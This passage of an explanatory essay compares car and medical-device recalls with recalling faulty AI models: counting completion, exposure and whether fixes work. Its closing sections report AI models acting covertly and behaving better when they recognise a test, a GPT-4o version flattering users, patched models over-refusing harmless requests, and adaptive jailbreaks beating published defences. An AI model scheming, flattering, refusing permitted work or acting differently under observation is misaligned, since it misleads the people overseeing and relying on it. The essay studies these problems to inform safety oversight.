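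As a result, a developer that finds a serious bypass in its own tests and closes it the same day normally doesn't have to report it. Nor would it normally have to report most dangerous advice its model gives. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot's wrong answer about a drug dose killed one person, that would ordinarily fall below the threshold.

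SB 53 can still make some repairs public, because it requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large weight update might qualify, but a changed system prompt probably would not. Even when an update qualifies, the release of the new version is what triggers the report, and the developer does not have to tell anyone that the old version was dangerous.

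### Can the vehicle test work for AI models?

Few binding performance standards apply to AI models, so a recall for breaching one would be rare at present. The safety-defect test does not depend on such standards. NHTSA could investigate Autopilot's collisions with fire engines without a standard for recognising fire engines, and a regulator could likewise examine how often a model gives dangerous answers and how bad the results are.

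Under the FDA's approach, a provider's published claims could serve as the specification. If a company advertises that its model refuses to help design nerve agents, and the model helps, the model isn't performing as represented. But companies could face fewer recalls by promising less, so a regulator would have to set its own minimum standard for the gravest harms.

Another difficulty is that a model's behaviour varies with the prompt, and can vary even for the same prompt. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists open-ended inputs and differing answers to similar prompts among the features that distinguish generative AI medical devices from ordinary software. But many car parts also fail only sometimes, and the 1975 wheels decision required a significant number of failures rather than failure on every journey.

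Applying that decision to a model requires choosing a denominator, and the choice can greatly change how risky the model appears. Suppose the invented provider's model, which handles 10 million requests a day, gives 100 dangerous answers a day. That is one answer in 100,000, which sounds tolerable. But if all 100 occur among 5,000 daily questions about drug doses, the rate for those questions is one in 50, which sounds far too high. A provider could truthfully publish either figure, so a recall report would need to state which requests it counts.

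An AI model's safeguards are part of the product, so a weak safeguard can be a defect even if only people who intend harm would exploit it. A safe that opens with a paper clip is defective, even though only a thief would try the paper clip. This answers the harder objection that nobody recalls a car because a driver deliberately hit someone with it, and that many of the worst harms from AI would come from people who want to cause them. The wheels decision is less help against this objection because, although it covers misuse that the manufacturer could foresee, it concerned the ordinary use of trucks, not crime.

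The EU's new ban on sexual images follows roughly this logic. It takes account of foreseeable misuse but excludes results that require significant technical modification of the system. By that standard, a provider would be responsible for a trick that anyone can type into a chatbot, but not for an expert retraining a copy of the model to remove its refusals. But no filter stops everything, so if every bypass were a defect, providers would be filing constantly and might look less hard for new ones. A more sensible rule would require a recall when a bypass is easy to repeat and gives access to something seriously harmful.

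A provider can recall a model that changes often if it has a record of which versions had the fault, and when. Providers may say that their models change too often for there to be a stable product to recall, but this is truer of chatbots than of the models that developers request by name.

Under device regulation, part of a device's identifier denotes its specific version or model, and a manufacturer that finds the same fault in further batches amends its first report instead of filing a new one. An AI provider could similarly list several affected snapshots in one report. The main problem is changes made under an unchanged name, because an outsider can't connect a harmful answer to a version unless the provider has logged which version was running at the time.

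### Four updates compared

The US vehicle test, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the US device rules were not written for general chatbots. The table shows how each would work if it did apply to one.

| Update | Vehicle test | EU AI Act | Device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tone becomes less chatty | Not a recall | No corrective action | Enhancement |
| A classifier patch closes a newly found bypass | Recall if the bypass created an unreasonable risk | Repair if the system was in breach; not a recall | Recall if the safeguard did not perform as represented |
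| A weight update removes dangerous medical advice | Recall | Repair, with notice to deployers and authorities | Recall, carried out as a correction |
| The provider shuts down a dangerous model and offers a fallback | Recall | Recall | Recall, probably as a correction |

The answer for the tone change holds only if no safety problem prompted it. In 2025, OpenAI removed a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, including by encouraging impulsive acts. If a tone makes people more likely to harm themselves, changing it is a safety repair, and the first row would match the third.

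Whether the classifier patch repairs a defect depends mostly on how easy the bypass was before the update and what it gave users. If the bypass takes an expert two weeks and yields information found in any library, the patch is an improvement under the vehicle test, and an enhancement under the device rules unless the provider had promised more. If any user can get working instructions for a weapon by copying a single sentence, the same patch probably repairs a defect. The EU would not call it a recall in either case.

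The weight update shows the widest gap between what the rules would require if they applied and what they do require. If they applied, all three sets of rules would make the provider tell somebody about the repair. But an ordinary chatbot is not a car, usually isn't a high-risk system and may not be a medical device. One user's injury would also rarely meet California's or New York's threshold. Under these laws, the provider can often remove the dangerous advice without telling the people who received it.

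A shutdown is the only one of the four that the EU would call a recall, because it disables a system that deployers already have. If the provider also turns away new customers, it withdraws the system as well. The reason for the shutdown matters more in the US. Switching off an old model to save money is a retirement, and a government order such as the one against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 need not rest on a product defect. Under the device rules, a shutdown would more naturally be a correction than a removal, because removal means physically moving a device.

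The fallback model needs its own assessment. Customers may have tested the original model for a particular job, such as summarising patient records, and the replacement could be safer in general but worse at that job. In the EU, a provider that offers the fallback for a high-risk use would have to make sure it also meets the AI Act's requirements.

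## How is completion counted, and do remote recalls reach everyone?

Regulators usually measure a recall's progress by its completion rate, the share of affected units recorded as having received the remedy. Carmakers have reported these figures to NHTSA for years, and the figures now cover many over-the-air recalls as well as dealer repairs.

### How the US counts repaired cars

A manufacturer first works out the affected population, meaning every vehicle that might have the fault. Each quarter it reports how many of those vehicles it has repaired, how many it has inspected and found not to need repair, and how many it cannot reach. The federal regulation on these reports, 49 CFR 573.7 (reproduced by FindLaw), requires the manufacturer to break down the unreachable vehicles by reason: export, theft, scrapping, failure to receive the notice, or something else. The regulation still requires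 only six quarterly reports, although the U.S. Code has required eight since 2021.

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) sets out how the agency turns these counts into a rate:

completion rate = (vehicles repaired + vehicles inspected that needed no repair) ÷ (affected population − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Vehicles returned to the manufacturer's inventory also count as remedied.

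Excluding cars from the total can change the completion rate a lot. Suppose a recall covers 1,000 cars. The manufacturer repairs 600 and finds that another 50 need no repair. It learns that 150 have been scrapped or exported, and the post office returns the letters for another 100. Measured against all 1,000 cars, the completion rate is 65%. Without the scrapped and exported cars it is 76%, and if the manufacturer also leaves out the cars whose owners it couldn't contact, it is 87%.

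Leaving a scrapped car out of the completion rate makes sense because nobody will drive it again, but a car whose owner never got the recall letter is probably still on the road. Leaving that car out raises the rate without making anyone safer. Manufacturers can also misclassify cars. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), one organisation found that as many as 50% of vehicles in transit were wrongly recorded as unreachable. NHTSA cannot independently check how many cars a manufacturer has repaired, or how many it was right to leave out.

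An average completion rate across several recalls also depends on how they are weighted. NHTSA normally weights them by the number of vehicles, so a recall of a million cars counts far more than a recall of a thousand. For BMW's 2014 recalls, NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2017) gives a weighted rate of 42% and an unweighted rate of 87%. The rates differ because BMW did well in several small recalls and badly in a large one. The weighted rate better indicates how many dangerous cars remained.

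Completion rates also depend on when they are measured. NHTSA's 2025 report uses the fifth quarter of reporting, while its annual list of completion rates uses the eighth. Under the regulation, the count starts when the manufacturer tells owners that a remedy is available. If the parts take a year to arrive, the quarterly figures don't include that year, though the delay does seem to lower completion later. NHTSA found completion rates of roughly 80% when a remedy was available within 60 days and roughly 50% when it took a year or more.

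### Why a third of recalled cars go unrepaired

In the April 2026 study, NHTSA put the weighted average completion rate at 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 and had at least five quarters of reports. For vehicles up to three years old, the rate is generally around 87%.

NHTSA considers vehicle age the main reason for low completion rates. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer usually knows who owns them. Older cars change hands, and their owners tend to use independent garages. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles have a change of owner or owner's address each year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices.

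In the Takata airbag recalls, the largest in US history, up to 30% of the vehicles were classed as unreachable. Some had been exported or destroyed without documents, and others sat broken down on private land.

Many owners who get the letter don't act on it. In a 2018 survey by the independent monitor of the Takata recalls, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason, and a later survey by the consultancy Stout found about the same. Owners can't always take time off work during a dealer's opening hours, and some need the vehicle to earn a living. Others distrust dealers or fear being sold extra work. Only half of the monitor's respondents were willing to travel up to 10 miles for a repair.

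Some owners also misunderstood the danger. The Takata inflators could explode and throw fragments into the car, but many owners thought the airbag might just fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would protect them. Others thought the recall letter was a scam.

Governments can push completion much higher by putting pressure on owners. Australia refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags and reached 99.9% completion. NHTSA cannot force owners to get repairs, and it warns that a registration ban would most hurt households with few other ways to travel.

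A remote repair avoids several of these obstacles. The owner does not have to book a visit or find other transport for the day, and the manufacturer can reach the car without knowing the owner's current address. Completion rates should therefore be higher.

### Completion rates for over-the-air recalls

The rates are indeed higher. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 covers recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report that year, including twelve by Tesla. Six of them appear below. Tesla repaired three of the six over the air: the windows, the Full Self-Driving beta and, according to Teslarati (2023), the brake-fluid warning. The other three concern parts that someone has to inspect or repair by hand. The dates of the owner letters come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V679* (2025), *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025), *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130*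 (2025) and *Recall Quarterly Report 23V385* (2025).

| Tesla recall | Repair | Vehicles | Start | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows could press too hard on a person | Over the air | 1,096,762 | Announced September 2022 | 99.3% |
| Full Self-Driving beta | Over the air | 362,758 | Filed February 2023 | 96.5% |
| Car could fail to detect low brake fluid | Over the air | 54,676 | Letters from December 2023 | 99.1% |
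| Seat belt could detach from its anchor | By hand | 15,869 | Letters from September 2023 | 87.4% |
| Second-row seat frame might be loose | By hand | 3,470 | Letters from April 2023 | 74.3% |
| Steering wheel could come off its column | By hand | 137 | Letters from July 2023 | 76.6% |

In the steering-wheel recall, 32 of the 137 cars had no recorded repair after eight quarters, even though the fault was easy to understand and Tesla had so few cars to find.

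NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls, because vehicle age, parts supply and the subject of the recall all affect the rate. Comparing recalls by one manufacturer from about the same time removes some of these differences, but not all. The recalls repaired by hand were also much smaller, and a few owners who don't get the repair can lower the rate of a small recall by several percentage points.

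Vehicle age explains part of the gap between completion rates for over-the-air recalls and the national average of 65.8%. Cars that can take remote updates are mostly recent, so the fairer comparison is with the 87% for vehicles up to three years old. Some dealer recalls do better than that. Toyota, which had no over-the-air recalls in 2024 according to Carscoops (2025), had completion rates between 90.7% and 98.7% for all nine of its recalls on NHTSA's list. But age can't explain the whole gap. The Full Self-Driving recall included cars from model year 2016 onwards, according to *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, a summary on a recall-tracking site, and it still reached 96.5%. Remote repair probably does raise completion rates, though for new cars perhaps by only a few percentage points over a well-run dealer recall. The advantage should grow as the cars get older and their owners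 stop visiting the manufacturer's workshops, provided the cars stay connected.

A high completion rate can still leave many cars unrepaired. In the Full Self-Driving recall, the unrepaired 3.5% amounted to about 12,700 cars, more than three times as many as the entire seat-frame recall covered.

### The cars that remote updates miss

Tesla's Autopilot recall covered just over 2 million cars. Tesla began sending the update on 12 December 2023, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 1,917,593 cars, or 94.4%, as remedied in the second quarter of 2024. More than six months after the first updates went out, about 114,000 cars still had no recorded repair.

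By the end of 2025 the completion rate was 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), and 23,728 cars remained unrepaired. Tesla recorded 1,858 repairs in the last quarter. At that pace, which had been falling, repairing the rest would take more than three years.

The report doesn't give reasons for the missing repairs. Some cars may have been offline for months or written off after a crash, and some owners may have received the update without installing it. Tesla reported no unreachable cars and removed none from the population, but some of the 2 million cars must have been scrapped or exported in two years. The completion rate among cars still in use is therefore probably a little higher than 98.8%. A manufacturer that removes too many cars from the population will overstate its completion rate.

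News reports sometimes give even higher figures, but these can measure eligibility for a remote repair rather than completion. Carscoops wrote that Tesla resolved 99.2% of its 2024 recalls with over-the-air updates. According to its tables, that is the share of recalled Teslas that were eligible for an update, whether or not they installed it. Only eight of Tesla's sixteen recalls that year were remote.

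Auto Remarketing's *Report shows Tesla, Stellantis, BMW drive busy Q3 for vehicle recalls* (2024) words a similar statistic more carefully, reporting that over-the-air updates "can" fix more than 34% of the vehicles recalled in 2024. This figure, from the recall-management software company BizzyCar, also measures the share of vehicles eligible for a remote fix.

### Repairs that exist only in the records

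A completion rate depends on repair records, and Ford has found that many of its records were wrong. In November 2024, a Ford quality team asked for an audit of software repairs that dealers had made during earlier recalls. The dealers had connected each car to a service tool that was supposed to install the new software, then closed the job. Ford compared the software recorded for each car with the version the recall required.

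The share of recorded repairs that had the correct software varied by recall. Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* reports 94.1% for one recall and 86.1% for another. For other recalls, Ford found 97.7%, 91.6%, 98.2% and 98.8%. AutoInformed reported that an audit completed in December 2025 found 89.84% for a 2020 recall.

These errors make the true completion rate lower than the reported one. If a manufacturer reports that it has repaired 80% of the affected cars, but only 86.1% of those cars have the right software, the true figure is about 69%.

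Ford had to recall the wrongly recorded cars again. Jalopnik's *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles* (2026) lists seven such recalls from June 2026. The largest involved Ford Focus cars from model years 2012 to 2018, which Ford had recalled in 2018 because a valve could stick open and make the engine stall. Some of these cars had the wrong software. For others, Ford had marked the repair as complete but could no longer tell which version was installed. These problems arose around the time Ford moved to a new service tool, and much of the historical data was missing.

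The owners of these cars had done what the recall letter asked and had good reason to think the fault was fixed. Because the cars were wrongly recorded as repaired, they dropped out of the reminders, possibly for up to eight years, and a buyer or dealer who looked one up would not have seen that it still needed the repair. Ford said it knew of no accidents or injuries related to the problem.

Ford's first count of affected cars was also wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V369* (2026), Ford explained that a filter setting had limited its search to the US market and left out cars in some US territories. The recall grew from 255,404 cars in June to 257,868 in July. A car missing from the count is in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the completion rate, so the rate can reach 100% without that car being fixed.

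Dealers installed all this software by hand, so the Ford cases are not evidence that over-the-air updates fail at the same rate. A connected car can report its own software version, which should make the record more reliable. But the cases do show that a repair marked complete is weak proof that the update was installed, and a server log showing that an update was sent would be weaker still. Ford now requires dealers to validate the software part numbers before closing a repair in the new Focus recall. Another recall was due to get an over-the-air update from October 2025, and Ford told dealers to look up each car before booking a visit in case the update had already been installed.

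Even a correct record proves only that the software is in the car. After the Autopilot recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software removed the danger.

### The FDA's effectiveness checks

The FDA counts differently, because its recall regulations provide for effectiveness checks. The company contacts the businesses and institutions it supplied, called consignees, by visit, telephone or letter to verify that they received the notice and acted on it. Each recall's plan sets the level of checking. The company contacts every consignee at level A, between 10% and 100% at level B, 10% at level C, 2% at level D and none at level E. The FDA may also do its own checks.

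In a status report, the company tells the FDA how many consignees it notified, how many responded, how many did not, and what the effectiveness checks found. A carmaker's report to NHTSA includes no similar check on whether its figures are true. Ford's audit was in effect a very thorough effectiveness check, but Ford happened to run it years later.

A 95% response rate doesn't mean that 95% of the pumps are safe, because a single consignee may be a hospital with hundreds of pumps. A manager may also report in good faith that the work is done when a pump has been overlooked in a cupboard. A 2% sample can reveal a serious, widespread problem, but it will usually miss one limited to a few sites.

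Checks of this kind would suit copies of a model that customers run themselves, because the provider has to ask those customers which version they are using. For hosted requests, the provider can find the version in its own logs.

### What should an AI provider count?

Every car in a recall has an identification number, so NHTSA can count cars. An AI model has no equally obvious unit to count. A provider could count requests, customer accounts, deployments (the separate products or services that use the model) or copies of the weights.

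Of the invented provider's 10 million daily requests, 7 million come through an alias, 2.5 million go to pinned snapshots and 500,000 go to customers' own copies. Once the provider points the alias to a repaired version, it can truthfully report that the fix covers 100% of alias traffic, but this is 70% of all requests.

As with cars, the completion rate depends on what is counted in the denominator. If the provider leaves out the customers' copies because it can't reach them, its rate rises from 70% to 74%. If it also leaves out the pinned snapshots because those customers chose to stay on them, the rate becomes 100%. Neither exclusion changes anything for the people whose requests still go to the faulty model. The provider should keep pinned snapshots in the denominator because, unlike scrapped cars, they are still in use.

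Counting accounts would give a different figure. If 9,000 customers use the alias, 900 use pinned snapshots and 100 run their own copies, the same fix reaches 90% of customers. This figure is useful for checking who has received a notice, but it gives a hobbyist the same weight as a hospital group. Counting deployments works better when one customer runs several products, because a company may update its public chatbot and forget an internal tool that calls the old version.

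Copies are the hardest to count, because one download can end up on a thousand servers or never run. The provider may know how many customers it gave the weights to, but with open weights it can't be sure of even that.

If the fault affects only some kinds of request, the provider should also count those separately. For example, hospitals on a pinned snapshot might send 4,000 of the 5,000 daily questions about drug doses. At most 1,000 would then go through the alias, so the fix that covers 70% of all use would cover no more than 20% of the dose questions.

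A provider should report several of these figures side by side, along with the number of requests it can measure and an estimate of those it can't. The estimate matters because the alias fix would cover 61% of all use if the customers' copies handled 2 million requests a day instead of 500,000.

### How long did people use the faulty version?

A final completion rate doesn't measure how quickly products were repaired. Two recalls can both reach 95%, one in a week and the other in two years. A measure of exposure adds up how much each faulty unit was used before it was repaired. For cars, this could be the number of unrepaired vehicles multiplied by the time they stayed unrepaired.

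Tesla's quarterly figures allow a rough comparison for July 2024 to June 2025, assuming that repairs were spread evenly within each quarter. The average car in the seat-belt recall went unrepaired for about 67 days of that year, compared with between eight and nine days in the Autopilot recall, even though the Autopilot owner letters had gone out five months later. Remote repair therefore did much better per car. But the Autopilot recall was so large that its cars spent a total of about 47,500 vehicle-years unrepaired, against 2,900 for the seat-belt recall.

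These totals measure opportunity for harm, not actual harm. They count a car that sits in a garage the same as a taxi, and a detached seat belt the same as a weak check on driver attention, though the two defects pose different dangers. Distance driven would be a better measure if manufacturers reported it.

AI providers are in a better position here because they can count actual use of the models they host. Take the invented provider over the 30 days after it discovers the fault:

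| What the provider does | Share of use covered on day 30 | Requests to the unprotected faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Repoints the alias after 1 day | 70% | 97 million |
| Repoints the alias after 10 days | 70% | 160 million |
| Does nothing for 29 days, then filters all hosted versions | 95% | 290.5 million |

The provider with the best final rate has the highest exposure, about three times that of the provider who acted on the first day. A regulator who saw only the rates would rank the providers in the wrong order. In the first case, 90 million of the 97 million requests come from pinned snapshots and customers' own copies, so after the first day a faster alias update could hardly have helped.

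## How can anyone tell that the fix worked?

Neither completion rates nor exposure figures measure whether the remedy works. A version number can prove that a car has the new software, but evidence that the danger is gone has to come from what happens on the road afterwards.

With a mechanical part, the two claims usually amount to nearly the same thing. A mechanic who replaces a loose bolt with one that holds has removed most of the danger. The claims differ more when the remedy is supposed to change behaviour, whether a driver's, a robotaxi's or a language model's.

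### NHTSA's recall query

When NHTSA doubts that a recall has solved the problem, it can open an investigation called a recall query. The agency's defects office then collects complaints and crash reports, questions the manufacturer and may test repaired vehicles itself. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

Five complaints can be enough for NHTSA to open a recall query. In October 2026 it opened one into a recall of Ford Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze while the truck was in reverse. Dealers had updated the software, but five owners reported that the image still froze, and Ford had told the agency of related failures. A query can also examine whether a recall included every affected product. A week later NHTSA opened one into battery packs in electric trucks and buses, partly because packs outside the recalled group had failed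 too.

The U.S. Code lets the government order further action, after a hearing, if it decides that a manufacturer has not reasonably met its duty to remedy a defect. A manufacturer can avoid this by filing a new recall itself.

### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Tesla's recall of about 2 million cars followed a long investigation of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Many turned out to be unrelated or the fault of another driver. Most of the rest were of three types. The most serious type, in which the car ran into something in its path, accounted for 211 crashes and 14 deaths.

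In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of those crashes, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. The drivers had still met Autopilot's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, so the checks were too weak.

Tesla described the defect in similar terms. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the prominence and scope of Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla said it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was filing the recall to resolve the investigation.

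The remedy had five parts, which the agency lists in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Drivers could choose to activate Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
- Away from motorways, the car demanded more attention as it approached traffic lights and stop signs.
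- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention warning became larger and moved higher on the screen.

On 25 April 2024, just over four months after the first updates went out, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009. By then the agency had identified 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed, including crashes of all three earlier types.

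| Type of crash | Before the recall (2018 to August 2023) | With the remedy installed (to April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car loses grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver accidentally turns off the steering while cruise control stays on | 111 | 5 |

These counts can't show how well the remedy worked. The later count of 20 crashes in four months was preliminary, and the cars received the update gradually, so it can't be compared directly with the 216 crashes of these types that NHTSA had counted in roughly the last year before the review ended. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash. It largely receives data only when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes that police report. To calculate a rate, the agency asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven on Autopilot with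 and without the remedy.

NHTSA ran a more direct test of its own at its research centre, comparing cars before and after the update with the camera obscured. It found no difference in when the warnings to the driver began. This suggests that one part of the system had not become stricter, at least when the camera could not see the driver. The test is weaker evidence about cars whose cameras are unobstructed.

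The agency's other main concern was the single-pull setting, the part of the remedy that dealt with accidental steering overrides, which had caused 111 of the earlier crashes. On cars already on the road, the setting was off by default, so owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on. They could turn it off again just as easily, even while driving. Leaving the choice to drivers may have been reasonable, since changing a familiar control overnight can cause confusion. But Tesla presumably counts a car as repaired in its quarterly reports even if the owner has never turned the setting on.

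Tesla also changed the remedy later, adjusting how sensitively the car monitored drivers after Autopilot came on, and NHTSA wanted to know why. The company had also sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. NHTSA says in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) that it will consider why these were not part of the recall. If crashes fell afterwards, it would be hard to tell which update caused the drop.

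Owners know that the Autopilot recall software arrived, but NHTSA does not appear to have announced whether it was enough, more than two and a half years after opening its query. In late August 2024 NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to submit the attachments to one of its answers, and no later step seems to be public. The agency has finished other old Tesla cases in the meantime. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed that investigation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low.

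### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, so judging whether a fix worked doesn't require accounting for a driver's behavior. The company also owns all of the cars, so it could install a fix in every one and know that it had done so.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. There were six more violations in Atlanta.

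In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed a different part of the software, which predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and needing to move on.

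The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to the Austin school district to reassure it about the software updates. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district counted five violations after that letter. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix, but that would explain only violations before 17 November. The district also had a video dated 1 December of another car passing a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

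Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December. It reported that all of them already had the remedy and that no collisions had occurred. The completion rate was therefore 100% on the day the recall began.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin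 school bus*.

The January incident may have had nothing to do with the fault that Waymo repaired. The car had stopped correctly, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's fix could have worked as intended and still left children exposed to the same danger from a different cause. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this, so Waymo would have had to test the whole service, including the people who advise the cars.

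In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because a majority of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Most incidents could come after the fix even if it made them less frequent, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. If there were 40 incidents in the two months before the fix and 60 in the following year, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 5. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates. Even a 75% reduction would not settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

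Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said in December 2025 it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman gives what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that their record was perhaps ten times worse than that of humans. Settling the matter would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars had met.

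More recently, Waymo has said it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a report on a little-known website. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and someone has to see a violation before police can issue a citation. Koopman points out that Austin reported so many cases mainly because its buses have enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on witnesses.

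The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses, but Waymo refused. A pause would have protected the children without anyone having to prove that the software worked, and given the company time to collect better evidence.

### Why one corrected answer proves little

An AI provider faces the same problem but has to test a much wider range of situations. Suppose a user reports that the provider's model recommended ten times the safe dose of a drug. The provider patches the model, asks the user's question again and gets the right answer.

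One safe answer from the patched model, to a question it previously answered dangerously, is very weak evidence that the fix worked. In the example, the model gave dangerous answers to one in 50 questions about drug doses before the patch. If it failed equally often on this question, it would have answered safely 49 times out of 50 even without the patch. The provider therefore has to ask the question many times, with the same settings and safeguards that customers get.

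A model that answers the reported question correctly a thousand times might still fail when the question is worded differently. Training on that question can teach the model one particular answer, and a filter may only recognise a phrase. A parent who asks about the same drug in Spanish, or who mentions a child's weight three messages later, might still get the old advice. The provider needs to test the model on new variants of the question, preferably written by people who have not seen the patch.

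### When a patch breaks something else

Waymo's August release caused what software engineers call a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. Training a language model can cause regressions in unexpected areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. An ordinary safety patch should be much less risky, because the training data in this experiment were deliberately bad, but the result shows why testing only the repaired topic isn't enough.

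A more common side effect is that the model refuses harmless requests. A model trained to be careful about drug doses may start refusing to tell a nurse the standard dose of paracetamol. If the provider tests only dangerous requests, it won't detect this problem, because even a model that refuses everything would pass.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) measured this cost for filters that Anthropic developed against requests for help with chemical and other weapons. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For the invented provider, which handles 10 million requests a day, that would mean 38,000 more refusals daily, most of them presumably of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reported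 a lower refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system, which would be 5,000 requests a day at that scale.

Several kinds of evidence are therefore useful, and each misses something:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original failing cases, repeated many times | The reported fault is still there | The same fault in other words |
| Fresh variants | The patch covers only familiar wordings | Situations that the testers did not imagine |
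| Tests of unrelated abilities and harmless requests | Regressions and excess refusals | Side effects outside the test set |
| Live monitoring | Failures in real use | Harm that users don't notice or report |
| Outside testers | Faults that the provider overlooked or explained away | Anything they lack the time or access to find |

Live monitoring can miss failures, just as Tesla's crash data can. A person who receives a plausible but wrong dose may never complain, and a classifier only flags what it can detect. Outside evidence, like NHTSA's own test and the cameras on Austin's buses, can fill some of these gaps.

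When the fix is a classifier, like the one that preceded Claude Fable 5's return in 2026, testers should evaluate the complete product. The underlying model may be unchanged, so the result depends on how often the classifier catches dangerous exchanges and how often it blocks harmless ones.

### Do safety patches generalise?

Research from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Some fixes work well beyond the examples used to make them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the model o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

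However, the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. Unlike most cars, a capable language model can sometimes tell when it is being tested, so tests of a patched model should look as much like real use as possible, and providers should compare the results with what they observe after release.

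Fixes have a worse record when people are trying to defeat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and related attacks. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original tests may have been honest, but they used attacks that were not adapted to the new defence.

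Anthropic's classifiers held up better. When the company invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, hundreds of people took part, and four got through all eight levels. For a recall, this result is more useful than a score on a fixed list of attacks, because the attackers could learn from their failures. It also shows that a few determined people can defeat a strong patch.

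A provider can reasonably expect a well-designed patch to help with unseen cases, but not equally with all of them. The patch will likely help least where someone is deliberately looking for cases it misses.

### How many clean tests are enough?

If testers ask a patched model a set of questions and find no dangerous answers, its true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers could have been lucky. They can use statistics to calculate how high that rate could plausibly be.

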